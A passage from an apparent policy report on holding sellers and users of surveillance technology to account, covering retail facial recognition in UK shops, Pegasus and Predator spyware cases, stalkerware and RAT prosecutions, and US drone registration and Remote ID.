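In August, Sainsbury's paused the system in its Dulwich shop after another innocent customer had to leave. The company again blamed human error and kept introducing the technology elsewhere, according to *Sainsbury's sticks with facial recognition despite "false shoplifter" controversy* (Neerman, 2026).

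These explanations may be accurate, but they define "the technology" very narrowly. Staff approached Rajah because they had received an alert that a suspect was in the shop. They then had to find that person by comparing customers' faces with a picture on a phone, which people sometimes get wrong. A supplier that sells alerts to busy shops can expect such mistakes, and can expect some staff to file careless reports. Shop workers are part of how the product works, and both the supplier and the retailer can reduce workers' errors through design and training.

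Calling a mistake human error also tends to shift responsibility to the most junior person involved. In Long's case, the suspended user is the only person known to have faced any consequence. The ICO confirmed in February 2026, more than nine months after the incident, that it was seeking information from B&M and Facewatch. It had published no outcome by early December. The ICO has also been criticised more widely for how it handles complaints from the public. Computer Weekly's *UK data regulator slammed over lack of action on complaints* (2026) reports a threat of legal action over thousands of complaints the ICO allegedly ignored.

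### Clearing one's name

Someone wrongly ejected from a shop must first work out what went wrong. The shop may have approached the wrong customer, the software may have confused two faces, or the watchlist may contain a false accusation. The retailer and Facewatch each have part of the information needed to find out.

Rajah contacted Facewatch and sent it a photograph of himself and a copy of his passport. The company then told him that he was not in its database. This process is called a subject access request, a legal demand for the data that an organisation holds about someone. Oddly, it requires the injured person to give a facial recognition company their photograph and identity documents to find out whether they are already in its database.

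Ian Clayton, a retired health and safety professional, had a similar experience after staff at a Home Bargains store told him to leave in February 2026. SmarterArticles reports that he rang the number on the Facewatch poster and heard a recording telling him to send an email. His subject access request showed that someone had wrongly linked him to a shoplifting incident. Long had to obtain the security footage to show that he had paid.

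All three were willing to pursue the matter. Someone too embarrassed to do so, or unwilling to send a passport to a stranger, might never learn about a false entry and could go on setting off alerts in other shops. Even those who succeed receive little compensation, and a £75 voucher is unlikely to persuade a supermarket chain to spend money on better checks.

### What a 99.98% accuracy rate means

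Facewatch says its system is 99.98% accurate. The figure is for matching faces, and its meaning depends on what Facewatch counts.

Facewatch sent 55,462 alerts in May 2026, according to Biometric Update's *Sainsbury's triples Facewatch facial recognition deployment across UK stores*. If 99.98% of them identified the right face, about 11 were wrong. Each wrong alert could lead staff to accuse an innocent person in public, but most shoppers would never encounter the problem.

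The same percentage would be much less impressive if it referred to everyone the cameras scanned. In a shop with 10,000 customers a week, one of whom is on the watchlist, an error rate of 0.02% would produce about two false alerts and one correct one. Two out of three alerts would be wrong, even though the system had handled 99.98% of customers correctly.

The first interpretation seems closer to what Facewatch means, because the figure describes matches that two algorithms and a human reviewer have checked. But the company judges its own matches, and SmarterArticles notes that the rate does not come from an independent audit against a standard benchmark. An average can also hide differences between groups. The Home Office has acknowledged that facial recognition cameras are more likely to misidentify Black and Asian people than white people, and women than men, according to Retail Gazette's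 *Shoppers wrongly accused of theft by facial recognition systems* (2026).

Under either interpretation, the rate leaves out two of the three kinds of mistake. It does not count people listed for something they did not do, or cases where staff approach the wrong customer after a correct alert. Staff would have thrown out both Long and Rajah even if Facewatch had matched every face correctly.

### The case for using it

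British shop workers experience 1,600 incidents of violence and abuse a day, according to the British Retail Consortium, an industry body. Convictions for shop theft rose by 20% in the year to March 2025. A guard can't remember every person who has threatened a colleague, especially if it happened at another branch, and the police can't guard every shop.

Sainsbury's says that theft, harm, aggression and antisocial behaviour fell by 46% during its first trial, and that more than 90% of the offenders identified did not come back. If the effect is close to that large, it benefits staff considerably. But the trial covered only two shops and was due to last eight weeks. The offenders who did not come back may be stealing from other retailers instead, and the trial can't show how much of the crime moved in this way.

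Sharing a watchlist partly addresses that problem, because an offender who moves to a nearby shop will set off an alert there too. But sharing also lets a false accusation spread. Stricter checks on new entries would keep most of the benefit, since a shop with footage of a real theft can easily provide it.

Facewatch's financial claims are harder to assess. Its chief executive estimates that the company prevented £64 million of theft in 12 months. He described the number of alerts in May as a record, so Facewatch probably sent no more than about 670,000 in that time. His estimate implies that the average alert prevented at least £95 of theft, which seems high because some alerts were for people who had come in to buy something.

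### Expansion and the planned code

Sainsbury's had the system in more than 55 shops by the summer of 2026 and planned to add it to another 150 before Christmas. Big Brother Watch reports that Tesco, the country's largest retailer, is adopting a different kind of facial recognition in about 3,000 shops. Trained staff use Tesco's system, from the New Zealand company Auror, to identify a suspect from still images after an incident. It does not scan people as they come in.

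Facewatch also plans to notify police within about four seconds when certain people enter a shop (Stan, 2026, *Facewatch will alert UK police in seconds when you're flagged*). In October the company began testing a separate service that compiles case files for police forces, but it would not say which forces were taking part. A false watchlist entry would do more damage if it could bring the police as well as a security guard.

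The government announced in November 2026 that it would develop a legal code for businesses, including shops, that use facial recognition against crime. The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) gives more detail about its plans for the police, which include a new watchdog that can seek a court injunction to stop a force from using the technology. The announcement mentions no equivalent power over shops.

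The existing regulator, the ICO, has already been firmer with the police. In October it gave the Metropolitan Police a reprimand and an enforcement notice over privacy failings linked to Auror's platform, according to Muncaster (2026) in *ICO Reprimands Met Over Third-Party Data Leak*.

William Webster, the official who oversees police use of biometrics and surveillance cameras, welcomed the planned code for businesses but asked how anyone would enforce it. His *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026) also questions whether the new watchdog will have enough resources. As of mid-November, the government had not introduced the Police Reform Bill, which is to contain the new framework, in Parliament. Until new rules take effect, shoppers must rely on data-protection law, which Facewatch broke without being penalised.

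## Pegasus and other spyware sold to governments

NSO Group, an Israeli company, sells governments a program called Pegasus that secretly takes over a phone. Like Clearview, NSO both develops its technology and supplies it to public bodies. With spyware, though, courts have held the companies accountable more than the governments that used it, which have mostly avoided penalties. An American court has ordered NSO to pay damages and stay off WhatsApp, and a Greek court has convicted four business people over a rival program, Predator.

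### How a government buys phone hacking

Pegasus can record a phone's screen, listen to calls and turn on the microphone and camera. *When Courts Reach The Merits, Spyware Loses* (Villegas Bravo, 2025) explains that it can infect a phone without the owner clicking on anything. Encrypted messaging doesn't protect against it, because encryption hides messages in transit and Pegasus reads them on the phone. Customers have reportedly used Pegasus against thousands of people, including President Macron of France and many journalists.

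A state that wanted to do this itself would need a hacking unit to find flaws in phone software that Apple and Google did not know about, and to find new ones whenever the companies fixed the old ones. NSO employs researchers who do this and, like Clearview, sells the result to many customers as a service. WhatsApp's lawyers told a court in 2024 that a customer only had to enter the target's phone number. They also said that a one-year licence cost up to $6.8 million, which almost any government can afford.

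NSO says it sells Pegasus only to governments, and Israel has to license its exports. The French foreign ministry now says that any actor can buy this kind of ability "off the shelf" (Martin, 2026, *Britain, France set out first guidelines for commercial hacking firms*), but that is too broad for Pegasus itself.

### WhatsApp's lawsuit

In October 2019 WhatsApp, which belongs to Meta, sued NSO in California over Pegasus attacks that had targeted about 1,400 WhatsApp users that year. NSO had opened WhatsApp accounts, used them to look for weaknesses in the app and then called the targets from them. Each call carried malicious code through WhatsApp's servers to the target's phone, and the target did not have to do anything.

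NSO argued that its customers were responsible because they were governments and chose whom to investigate. It said it was only their agent and so shared their immunity from lawsuits. An American appeals court rejected the immunity claim in 2021, holding that the statute on foreign immunity covers states and their agencies, not private companies that work for them. The Supreme Court let that decision stand in 2023.

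In December 2024 Judge Phyllis Hamilton (not the Judge Hamilton of the Clearview appeal) found NSO liable under federal and Californian computer-hacking laws and for breach of contract. NSO could not avoid liability by blaming its customers, regardless of who had picked the targets, because NSO itself had sent its code through WhatsApp's servers, used those servers to learn about the targets' phones and broken WhatsApp's terms of service. Hamilton also found that NSO had violated orders to hand over evidence.

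Selling Pegasus as a service let governments with no hackers of their own use it, but it also kept NSO involved in the attacks, which exposed the company to legal liability. If NSO had delivered a copy of the software and left each government to run it, WhatsApp would probably have had a much weaker case.

### From $167 million to $4 million

In May 2025 a jury ordered NSO to pay WhatsApp $444,719 in compensation and about $167 million in punitive damages, roughly 376 times as much. American courts seldom allow a ratio above nine to one, and in October 2025 Judge Hamilton cut the punitive damages to $4 million on that basis, according to CyberScoop's *Judge forbids NSO Group from targeting WhatsApp users*. A higher ratio would have required "particularly egregious" conduct, and Hamilton wrote that there had "not yet been enough cases" of unlawful surveillance in the smartphone era for her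 to conclude that NSO's conduct met that standard.

There are so few cases partly because spyware companies have often had them dismissed before a court considered the merits. The nine-to-one ratio was also applied to a very small sum, because the $444,719 covered WhatsApp's costs of dealing with the attack but not the harm to the people NSO's customers were spying on. If a court had valued that harm at $10,000 per target, compensation would have been $14 million, and the same ratio would have allowed $126 million in punitive damages. NSO owes about $4.4 million, or roughly $3,200 per target. The total is less than the top price of a one-year licence, and the judgment gives none of it to the targets.

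The same order permanently barred NSO from targeting WhatsApp and its users. NSO had told the court that such an injunction could force it out of business, so the injunction may prove a heavier penalty than the damages. But the order does not bind NSO's customers or cover Meta's other products. NSO has appealed the liability ruling, the injunction and the damages. The two sides were still filing written arguments in mid-2026, according to the Knight Institute's *WhatsApp v. NSO Group* (2026).

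WhatsApp has had trouble enforcing the injunction. In June 2026 it asked Hamilton to hold NSO in contempt, saying that an investigator at Meta had found 23 new accounts with technical signs of NSO testing. WhatsApp would not explain in detail how he had found them, because spyware companies could use the explanation to avoid detection. Hamilton called this choice "a calculated risk" and refused the request in October for lack of "clear and convincing evidence" (Smalley, 2026, *Judge denies WhatsApp's bid to hold spyware maker in contempt*).

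WhatsApp had no obvious good option. Revealing its methods might help it win a motion but could also cause it to miss the next attack. Apple faced the same problem and dropped its own suit against NSO in September 2024. Courts can sometimes let a judge or an independent expert see evidence that the other side cannot, but a defendant can fairly object to being punished on evidence it cannot challenge.

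### Why the governments escaped

WhatsApp did not sue the governments behind the attacks, and such a suit would probably have failed because foreign states are immune from most lawsuits in American courts. There is an exception for some injuries in the United States, but it applies only if the entire wrong takes place there, so governments can generally avoid liability by hacking from abroad. In 2017 a federal appeals court dismissed a suit by an American citizen in Maryland who said that Ethiopia had infected his computer with another company's spyware, because Ethiopia had allegedly acted from outside the United States.

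British courts have been more willing to hear such cases. In 2022 the High Court allowed Ghanem Al-Masarir, a Saudi satirist living in London, to sue Saudi Arabia over Pegasus, and in January 2026 it awarded him more than £3 million. Saudi Arabia had stopped taking part in the case by then. State immunity protects most state property from seizure, so he may never collect the money.

Most victims never get that far, because they don't know they've been hacked. No rule requires governments to tell them, and Villegas Bravo notes that specialists need weeks to investigate an infection. Even then, the victim may learn that the program was Pegasus but not which government used it.

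Journalists and other staff at El Faro, a Salvadoran news outlet, were attacked with Pegasus at least 226 times between June 2020 and November 2021, more often in the days before they published major investigations. They sued NSO in California, asking the court to make it name the customer responsible and delete the information collected. A judge dismissed the case in 2024 as "entirely foreign", but an appeals court revived it. The trial court dismissed it again on 30 September 2026, this time for lack of jurisdiction, according to *Judge dismisses spyware case brought by Salvadoran journalists targeted with Pegasus* (Smalley, 2026). The journalists plan to appeal again.

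WhatsApp won partly because its servers were in California. The journalists argued that the attacks had also used infrastructure there, but this argument failed. WhatsApp spent six years and a great deal of money on its case and recovered damages for its own costs, but the people whose messages a government had read could not find out which government it was.

### The Greek trial

Immunity protects a state only from foreign courts, so its own prosecutors can still charge the officials responsible if they are willing to. Greece is the best test so far because some of the people involved have stood trial.

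The Greek scandal began in 2022, when a journalist, Thanasis Koukakis, and an opposition leader, Nikos Androulakis, discovered that someone had targeted their phones with Predator. The spyware comes from Intellexa, a company founded by Tal Dilian, a former Israeli intelligence officer. It was used on more than 90 people in Greece in 2020 and 2021, according to local reports cited by The Record, and the targets included ministers and military officials. The head of the intelligence service and the prime minister's chief of staff lost their jobs. The government denied any political involvement.

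In February 2026 an Athens court convicted Dilian and three others of offences that included unlawfully accessing information systems and violating the privacy of communications. Amnesty International's *Greece* (2026) identifies the others as Dilian's business partner Sara Hamou, the former Intellexa manager Felix Bitzios and Yiannis Lavranos, whose company allegedly bought Predator. The court sentenced each of the four to 126 years and eight months in prison. Human Rights Watch's *Greek Court Finds Spyware Executives Guilty* (2026) explains that they can serve at most eight years because the offences were misdemeanours, and that the court suspended the sentences until the appeal is over.

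All four defendants came from the business side. Greece's Supreme Court had cleared the intelligence service and political officials in July 2024.

Dilian makes much the same argument as NSO. He says that the technology went only to governments, that they were responsible for how they used it and that he will not be a scapegoat, according to The Straits Times' *Greek wiretapping victims sue spyware firm Intellexa for damages* (2026). He has also claimed in a court document that he lawfully sold Predator to the Greek state, as reported in Skai.gr's *ΠΑΣΟΚ και ΣΥΡΙΖΑ ζητούν παρέμβαση της Δικαιοσύνης για τους ισχυρισμούς Ντίλιαν* (2026). This claim suits him, but it deserves an answer. If it is true, the court has convicted the suppliers and left out the state that used the spyware. If it is false, private individuals were spying on Greek ministers and military officials, and the state should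 have a strong interest in investigating them.

In November 2026, the Supreme Court's prosecutor declined to open a new investigation after a complaint from a serving intelligence official, according to *Στο αρχείο και πάλι η υπόθεση των υποκλοπών* (Μουστάκα, 2026). The four defendants' appeal was due to begin in December.

Eight victims are also suing Intellexa and 13 individuals for €1 million each, with a hearing due in April 2027. Koukakis has taken Greece to the European Court of Human Rights, arguing that the state failed to investigate properly, according to Dnews' *Greek Predator Spyware Case Moves to European Human-Rights Court* (2026). Greece has accepted the court's authority, so it cannot claim immunity there.

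### Blacklists, sanctions and voluntary codes

Governments have also tried to restrict the trade. In November 2021 the United States put NSO on its Entity List, so American firms need a licence to supply it with technology. The listing makes it harder for NSO to buy what it needs but doesn't stop other governments from buying Pegasus.

Financial sanctions are stricter, because they freeze a person's American assets and generally forbid Americans to do business with them. The US Treasury imposed them on Dilian, Hamou and several Intellexa companies in March 2024, and on Bitzios and others that September. In December 2025 it lifted them from three people, including Hamou, saying they had taken steps to separate themselves from Intellexa. The Athens court convicted her two months later. The two decisions are consistent, since sanctions are aimed at future conduct and the trial was about 2020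 and 2021. But people in the spyware trade could reasonably conclude that American sanctions are negotiable.

Britain and France lead the Pall Mall Process, a diplomatic effort that produced a code of practice for governments in 2025. Twenty-seven countries have signed it. Guidelines for companies followed in November 2026, and Martin reports that 14 governments endorsed them at a conference attended by 43 countries. Under the guidelines, companies should vet customers and halt sales when there is a credible risk of serious misuse. The guidelines are voluntary and carry no penalties. Greece took part but did not sign, according to ΤΑ ΝΕΑ's *Μια δύσκολη εξίσωση πριν από το Εφετείο για τις υποκλοπές* (2026).

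Campaigners had wanted compulsory "kill switches", which would let a supplier disable spyware that a customer was misusing. *Industry guidelines for offensive cyber tools unveiled through international Pall Mall Process* (Starks, 2026) quotes several critics who find the guidelines too weak. The guidelines could still matter if governments, the industry's main customers, refused to buy from companies that ignored them, but this would put governments' own purchases at risk. Some participants in the process have complained that Britain and France restrict other states' access to these tools while promoting their own spyware industries.

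There is little evidence that any of this has shrunk the market. Allison Pytlak of the Stimson Center, a think tank, told Starks that there is no clear way even to track what countries are doing. NSO has stayed in business despite being put on the Entity List, and an American investment group took control of it in 2025. NSO may well have lost business because of the restrictions, but its customers can turn to competitors. According to Villegas Bravo, the US government has itself used spyware from one competitor, Paragon.

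New spyware products also keep appearing. In December 2026 Apple removed UltraMob, a commercial spyware program that had spent six months in its App Store disguised as a support app and targeted Italian iPhone users, according to The Hacker News' *Commercial iPhone Spyware UltraMob Went Undetected on Apple's App Store* (2026). Apple checks apps before admitting them to the store, so even a strong control on distribution can miss spyware for months.

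### Phone-hacking kits in criminal hands

Export licences and customer checks depend on the capability staying with the customer. By 2026 criminals were using leaked kits to break into iPhones on a large scale. The security firm iVerify attributed about 75% of the spyware infections it detected to criminals with such kits, and the other 25% to commercial spyware of the kind sold to governments. *Cybercriminals are increasingly infecting regular people with spyware* (Smalley, 2026) reports an infection rate of 1.07 per 1,000 consumer scans. People who scan their phones may already suspect something, so the rate among all iPhone owners could be lower. iVerify also sells protection against spyware, so it has a commercial interest in these findings. But the infected employees at its customers were often ordinary staff, which is not what one would expect from governments hunting dissidents.

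One criminal group, which researchers call MoldyRoost, spread its attacks by buying online ads in bulk. If someone tapped one of the ads on an iPhone with out-of-date software, the phone could be infected as soon as the page opened. The tools could steal passwords, messages, photos and the recovery phrases that give access to cryptocurrency. Roshan and Stein (2026), in *MoldyRoost*, linked more than 480 advertising domains to the group between May and November 2026, with targets in over 47 countries. They describe the tools as "nation-state-grade" and found that the group had not written them.

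MoldyRoost needed money for ads and enough skill to run the operation, but somebody else had already done the hardest part, which was building the kit. A supplier like NSO can cut off a customer who misuses its service, but nobody can cut off a criminal who has a copy of the kit. To hold someone responsible, an injured person would have to find either the anonymous gang or whoever built and then lost the kit. In a claim against the builder, they would also have to show that the builder had been careless with it.

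For now, most of the practical protection comes from intermediaries. Apple can fix the flaws, but only for people who install the updates. WhatsApp plans to require users with vulnerable versions of iOS to update, according to *WhatsApp to Force iPhone Users to Update iOS* (The Hacker News, 2026). It can do this without identifying attackers or winning a lawsuit. Advertising companies could also stop some attacks, since the group had to buy its ads from someone. Meta's WhatsApp business spent years suing NSO, but *An Instagram ad was all it took* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes leaked kits reaching employees' iPhones through an ad on Instagram, which Meta also owns.

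## Stalkerware and hacking kits sold to individuals

Individuals can also buy surveillance software, for far less than a government pays for Pegasus. Stalkerware is an app that secretly monitors another person's phone, and sellers often market it to people who suspect a partner of cheating. A remote-access trojan, or RAT, lets its buyer control another person's computer. American courts have convicted two makers of stalkerware apps since 2014, and neither went to prison after sentencing. Makers and users of RATs have received heavier sentences, but police have arrested only a small fraction of the buyers.

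### Prices and buyers

A buyer usually needs the target's phone for a few minutes to install stalkerware, which is easy for someone who lives with the target. The app then copies messages, calls and locations to an online account that the buyer can check from anywhere. SpyFone, an American product, started at $99.95 a year, according to The Record. Malwarebytes' *FTC bans SpyFone and its CEO from continuing to sell stalkerware* (2021) reports that the company also sold phones with the software already installed, starting at $495. A buyer could give one of these phones to the target.

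The buyer of a remote access trojan (RAT) can install it without physical access to the victim's computer, by sending a link that installs the program when the victim clicks it. The buyer can then read files, record keystrokes and turn on the webcam. Blackshades, a RAT that cost $40, automated much of this work. *The Blackshades Global Takedown*, by the federal prosecutor Preet Bharara (2014), describes a feature that sent infected links to a victim's contacts and another that locked a victim's files and came with a sample ransom note. A later RAT, Imminent Monitor, cost $25.

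The makers of both programs advertised on hacking forums, but not all their customers were professional thieves. The Australian Federal Police (2022) identified 98 people in Australia who had bought Imminent Monitor through PayPal, and 14 were respondents to domestic violence orders. Eleven of the 14 had bought it while the order was active or within two years of its issue. This is a small sample from one country, but it suggests some people bought a general hacking tool to spy on a partner or former partner.

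### The pcTattletale case

Bryan Fleming ran pcTattletale from Michigan and sold it openly. The program recorded a phone's screen so that the buyer could watch everything the owner did on it. In a YouTube video, Fleming recommended the program to people who thought a spouse was being dishonest and promised that the phone's owner would not be able to see it.

In June 2021 Homeland Security Investigations, a federal agency, began investigating pcTattletale and more than 100 other websites that sold stalkerware. The Record's *Stalkerware operator pleads guilty in rare prosecution* describes the undercover work. An agent first posed as a marketer, and Fleming, who ran pcTattletale, sent him advertising banners, including one about catching a cheating husband. The agent then posed as a customer who wanted to monitor a boyfriend, and Fleming offered to help. The agent paid $99.99 for a three-device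 subscription. Investigators later searched Fleming's emails and found one from a customer who worried that the purchase would show up on her boyfriend's credit card receipt. Fleming had replied that it could appear as a "generic computer scan".

Agents arrested Fleming in December 2022, and he pleaded guilty in January 2026. In April a judge sentenced him to the one day he had already spent in custody, a $5,000 fine and supervised release, according to CyberScoop's *pcTattleTale stalkerware maker sentence includes fine, supervised release*. heise online's *Stalkerware sales treated lightly by US court* adds that sentencing guidelines suggested up to six months in prison and that he must also forfeit assets connected with the crime.

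Fleming told the court that he gained only about 1,200 customers a year. If each paid $99.99, the fine equaled about two weeks of sales. He may have had many more customers, because a hacker who broke into the company in 2024 counted 138,000.

No victim told the court how the crime had affected them, which may partly explain the light sentence. Many people never discover that a partner has monitored them, and some who do may be afraid to say so. American sentences for computer crime depend heavily on identified victims and financial losses, according to Eurojust's *Operation BlackShades* (2015), an evaluation by the EU agency that helps prosecutors work together across borders. A woman whose husband reads her messages may suffer badly without losing any money.

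The last stalkerware maker convicted before Fleming was Hammad Akbar, in 2014. His company in Lahore, Pakistan, sold an app called StealthGenie. Like Fleming, he pleaded guilty and avoided prison. He paid a $500,000 fine, a hundred times Fleming's, and VOA reports that he had to hand over the app's source code. The target market in his business plan was people who suspected their partners of cheating, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Pakistani Man Indicted for Selling 'StealthGenie' Spyware App*.

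Akbar lived abroad, but the authorities arrested him in Los Angeles, and a judge could order the FBI to disable his website because it ran from a data centre in Virginia. Eva Galperin of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, told The Record that many other sellers stay out of reach of American authorities. She said she could count on one hand the companies that had faced consequences.

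### Why the seller's stated purpose matters

The criminal cases against Fleming and Akbar rested on Section 2512 of Title 18 of the U.S. Code, which dates from 1968. The law bans making, selling or possessing a device that a person knows, or has reason to know, is by design "primarily useful" for secretly intercepting communications, and the maximum sentence is five years. It exempts government agencies and their contractors, so a company can sell American police a tool that it could not sell to a private individual.

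Congress wrote 18 U.S.C. § 2512 with hidden microphones in mind. The U.S. Department of Justice's *1060. Scope of 18 U.S.C § 2512 Prohibitions* explains that the law covers a transmitter in a martini olive and microphones disguised as cuff links or cigarette packs. These designs serve only to hide the device. The law does not cover the directional microphones that broadcasters use at sports events, which have an ordinary use even though a spy could use one to listen to a private conversation.

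Software is harder to classify because parents can monitor a child's phone with the same functions that a stalker uses, and IT staff routinely control computers remotely. A separate part of the law is therefore important because it bans advertising any device for secret interception, even if that is not the device's main use.

Suppose two firms sell identical monitoring apps, either of which a stalker could use. One firm advertises its app for catching a cheating husband, and the other for keeping children safe. The first firm can be guilty for its advertisement alone. To convict the second, prosecutors must prove that the app is primarily useful for secret interception, and the firm can cite the parents who use it. A hidden icon would help the prosecution, since a parent who monitors a child openly doesn't need one, but the case would still be harder to win than the one against the first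 firm.

Fleming's advertising made the prosecutors' job much easier. According to Smalley's *First stalkerware maker prosecuted since 2014 receives no jail time*, his website warned customers not to use the app illegally but also promoted it for spying on partners and employees without their consent. A more careful seller would have kept the warning and changed the advertisements. In 2021, CyberScoop reported that experts saw stalkerware marketed for parental control as a "big loophole".

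This limit makes sense because, without it, people who made or sold ordinary remote-support software could face prison if a few customers misused it. However, the law gives sellers little reason to make misuse harder if their products have enough legitimate uses, even when they could easily do so by adding a visible icon.

### The ban on SpyFone

The FTC can bring a civil case against a company for failing to take reasonable steps to ensure that customers use a monitoring app lawfully, without proving that the app is primarily for spying. In 2019 it settled its first stalking-app case, against Retina-X Studios. The settlement let Retina-X sell apps that bypass a phone's security only if it took such steps, according to App Developer Magazine's *FTC cracks down on stalking apps*.

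The FTC went further in 2021 and banned SpyFone and its chief executive, Scott Zuckerman, from the surveillance business. It alleged that SpyFone had helped stalkers and lacked basic security measures (FTC, 2021). In 2018 a hacker had obtained photos, audio recordings and locations from about 2,200 people. Zuckerman told customers he was working with security firms and would coordinate with the police, but he did neither. The settlement required the company to notify people whose phones its apps might have monitored. For someone who did not know about the app, that notice could be more useful than a fine paid to the government.

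The ban applies to Zuckerman personally. SpyFone has since closed, and if the order had covered only the company, he could have sold the same product under another name.

In June 2025 Zuckerman asked the FTC to cancel the order or exempt his new businesses from the order's audits and reporting rules. He argued that SpyFone no longer existed and that the rules burdened unrelated work. The FTC refused in December 2025, replying that the ban was intended to end SpyFone's business and that his new companies collected significant amounts of personal information. He had also broken the order, because his data-security programme had not met its requirements. Only six of the 27 public comments supported him, including one of his own and two from close friends.

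Rohit Chopra, then an FTC commissioner, supported the action against SpyFone but doubted that civil powers would be enough against the trade, and he hoped prosecutors would use criminal law. Fleming's case suggests that criminal prosecution does not always bring a heavier penalty. He received a small fine and no further time in custody, while Zuckerman, who faced a civil case and was not convicted, is still subject to a ban and regular audits.

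### Arresting the buyers

Police pursued both the makers and the users of Blackshades, a program that had infected more than half a million computers. Over two days in May 2014, they searched 359 homes in 16 countries and arrested 97 people, according to Eurojust. The program's Swedish owner, Alex Yücel, later received 57 months in prison and forfeited $200,000.

Two customers from the New York area also went to prison, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Swedish Co-Creator Of “Blackshades” Malware*. Kyle Fedorek, who stole account information from more than 400 people, received two years. Marlen Rappa, who spied on people through their webcams, received a year and a day, as did an employee who helped run Blackshades. All of them served far longer than Fleming did for selling stalkerware. Blackshades did more measurable damage, and Yücel pleaded guilty to computer hacking itself.

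The law on buyers varied from country to country. In one country, possession of the program was important evidence, but elsewhere prosecutors had to show that it was made mainly for illegal use or had caused damage to identified victims. British police also tried a cheaper approach, sending warning letters and emails to about 500 buyers and visiting about 100. They contacted several times as many buyers as police arrested worldwide, though it is unclear how many of those contacted stopped.

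Five years later, an operation led by Australian police targeted the spyware Imminent Monitor. Eurojust's *International crackdown on RAT spyware; which takes total control of victims' PCs* (2019) reports more than 14,500 buyers in 124 countries. Police arrested 13 of the "most prolific users", or about one buyer in 1,100. In July 2022, the Australian Federal Police still gave the number of arrests as 13.

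Blackshades buyers faced a higher risk of arrest. The company made about $350,000 at $40 a copy, or about 8,750 sales. If each sale was to a different person and all 97 people arrested were buyers, police arrested about one buyer in 90. The true share could be higher if some customers bought several copies, or lower because some of those arrested worked for Blackshades.

### How much one arrest in 1,100 can deter

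If every Imminent Monitor user whom police arrested had received Rappa's sentence of 366 days, the average across all buyers would be about eight hours in prison. With ten-year sentences, it would be a little over three days. These are high estimates, because an arrest does not always lead to a conviction or a prison sentence.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the police, because buying Imminent Monitor was not illegal in Australia and some customers may never have used it on anyone else's computer. If only one buyer in ten committed a crime with it, an offender's chance of arrest was about one in 110. News of police raids in several countries may also have frightened buyers who were never in much danger of arrest.

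But police concentrated on the heaviest users, so somebody who spied on one former partner probably faced a much lower risk than the average. *The Rat Trap*, by the Australian Federal Police, notes that none of the 13 arrests took place in Australia, where the 14 respondents to domestic violence orders had bought the program. The federal police had sent information about suspects to state forces.

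American law allows prosecutors to charge someone just for possessing stalkerware, if the person knows or should know what it is for. Prosecutors rarely pursue individual users. In an unusual 2014 case, a Californian named Nyunt pleaded guilty to wiretapping law enforcement communications. Nyunt had already pleaded guilty in state court to burglary, identity theft and other crimes, according to the U.S. Department of Justice. A person who secretly reads a partner's messages is much less likely to come to police attention.

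The police achieved far more against Imminent Monitor by shutting down the product. It stopped working for all 14,500 buyers, including those no police force had investigated. This was probably possible because the program depended on servers or other services that its maker controlled. If each copy had worked independently, arresting the maker would have stopped new sales but not existing use.

The case also shows why victims could expect little compensation from the maker. Australian police charged a 24-year-old man in 2022 and alleged that he had written the program at 15. They estimated that he earned between $300,000 and $400,000 from it and said he had spent most of the money on food deliveries and other everyday purchases. There were probably tens of thousands of victims, and even if he had saved $400,000, splitting it among 20,000 people would have given each of them $20.

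### What else reduced supply

pcTattletale stayed in business for well over a year after agents arrested Fleming, and closed only after a hacker defaced its website and published its data in May 2024. The breach also harmed the people whom customers had been watching. The company had stored more than 300 million screenshots, according to heise online, and the published data reportedly included captured messages. CyberScoop reports that researchers at the security firm ESET found poor data protection in dozens of stalkerware apps in 2021, so breaches could close other sellers too, with similar harm to the people being watched.

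App stores can ban stalkerware, which makes it harder to find and install. A ban doesn't stop a buyer willing to turn off a phone's protections and install an app from elsewhere, as SpyFone required its customers to do. Store checks can also miss spyware, as Apple's did with UltraMob.

Antivirus software can help a victim by detecting a known spyware program, without a court having to identify who installed it. It works less well if the spyware is already on the device. Imminent Monitor could disable the antivirus software on a victim's computer. SpyFone appeared in a phone's settings as "System Service", which few people would think to remove.

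The market may be shrinking slowly. In a report produced with Galperin, AV-Comparatives, a laboratory that tests security software, found 17 stalkerware products on sale in 2025, down from 20 in 2021. The figures do not show how many people those products monitored or why the number fell. They also do not account for the size of each seller. By the hacker's count, pcTattletale alone had 138,000 customers.

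## Consumer drones

Police had to find the buyers of hacking tools before they could pursue them. Drone regulators have tried to avoid that problem by requiring pilots to register and most drones to broadcast a kind of number plate. In the United States, the pilot is responsible for almost everything that happens in flight, and regulators have required much less of manufacturers. DJI, the Chinese company that leads the world market for small drones, nevertheless programmed its drones to stay away from airports and other sensitive places. It removed that safeguard for American customers in January 2025, saying that responsibility lay with them.

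### Registration and pilot licences

Learning to fly a model aircraft used to take months. A camera drone uses GPS to hover in place when the pilot lets go of the controls, so beginners can send one a mile away the day they buy it. Many new pilots had never read an aviation rule. In August 2015, drones flew close to airliners at New York's Kennedy airport three days in a row, as Leswing reported in *Why Your Drone Can't Fly Near Airports Anymore* (2015).

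The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American airspace, began registering hobbyists that December. The rule covered drones heavier than 250 grams (0.55 pounds). Owners paid $5 and marked a registration number on the aircraft.

John Taylor, a hobbyist from Maryland, sued the FAA over its requirement that hobbyists register their drones. Congress had told the agency in 2012 that it "may not promulgate any rule or regulation regarding a model aircraft". In May 2017 a federal appeals court held in *Taylor v. Huerta* that a drone flown for fun was a model aircraft and that the registration requirement was a rule, so the FAA could not apply it to hobbyists. The agency offered to refund the $5 registration fee.

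Congress restored registration through the annual defence bill in December 2017, less than seven months after Taylor's victory. In 2018 it repealed the exemption for model aircraft and required hobbyists to pass a safety test.

Commercial drone pilots have had their own rules, known as Part 107, since 2016. They must pass an exam, hold a certificate, keep the drone in sight and generally stay below 400 feet. The drone must weigh less than 55 pounds. In 2021, the FAA relaxed some restrictions on flying over people and at night. Almost all of these duties fall on the operator.

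### How Remote ID finds a pilot

Nobody on the ground can read a registration number on a drone 300 feet up. The FAA therefore adopted Remote ID and began to enforce it in March 2024. About once a second, the drone broadcasts its serial number, position, height and speed, and the position of the pilot's controller. Anyone nearby with a suitable phone or receiver can pick up the signal. Some proposals for identifying the users of AI models resemble this system.

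The message doesn't contain the pilot's name. A police officer who receives it can walk to the controller's position or look up the serial number in DiSCVR, an FAA tool that police access through the Department of Homeland Security. If the owner has registered the drone, the lookup gives their name and address. The police may still have to show that the owner was flying it.

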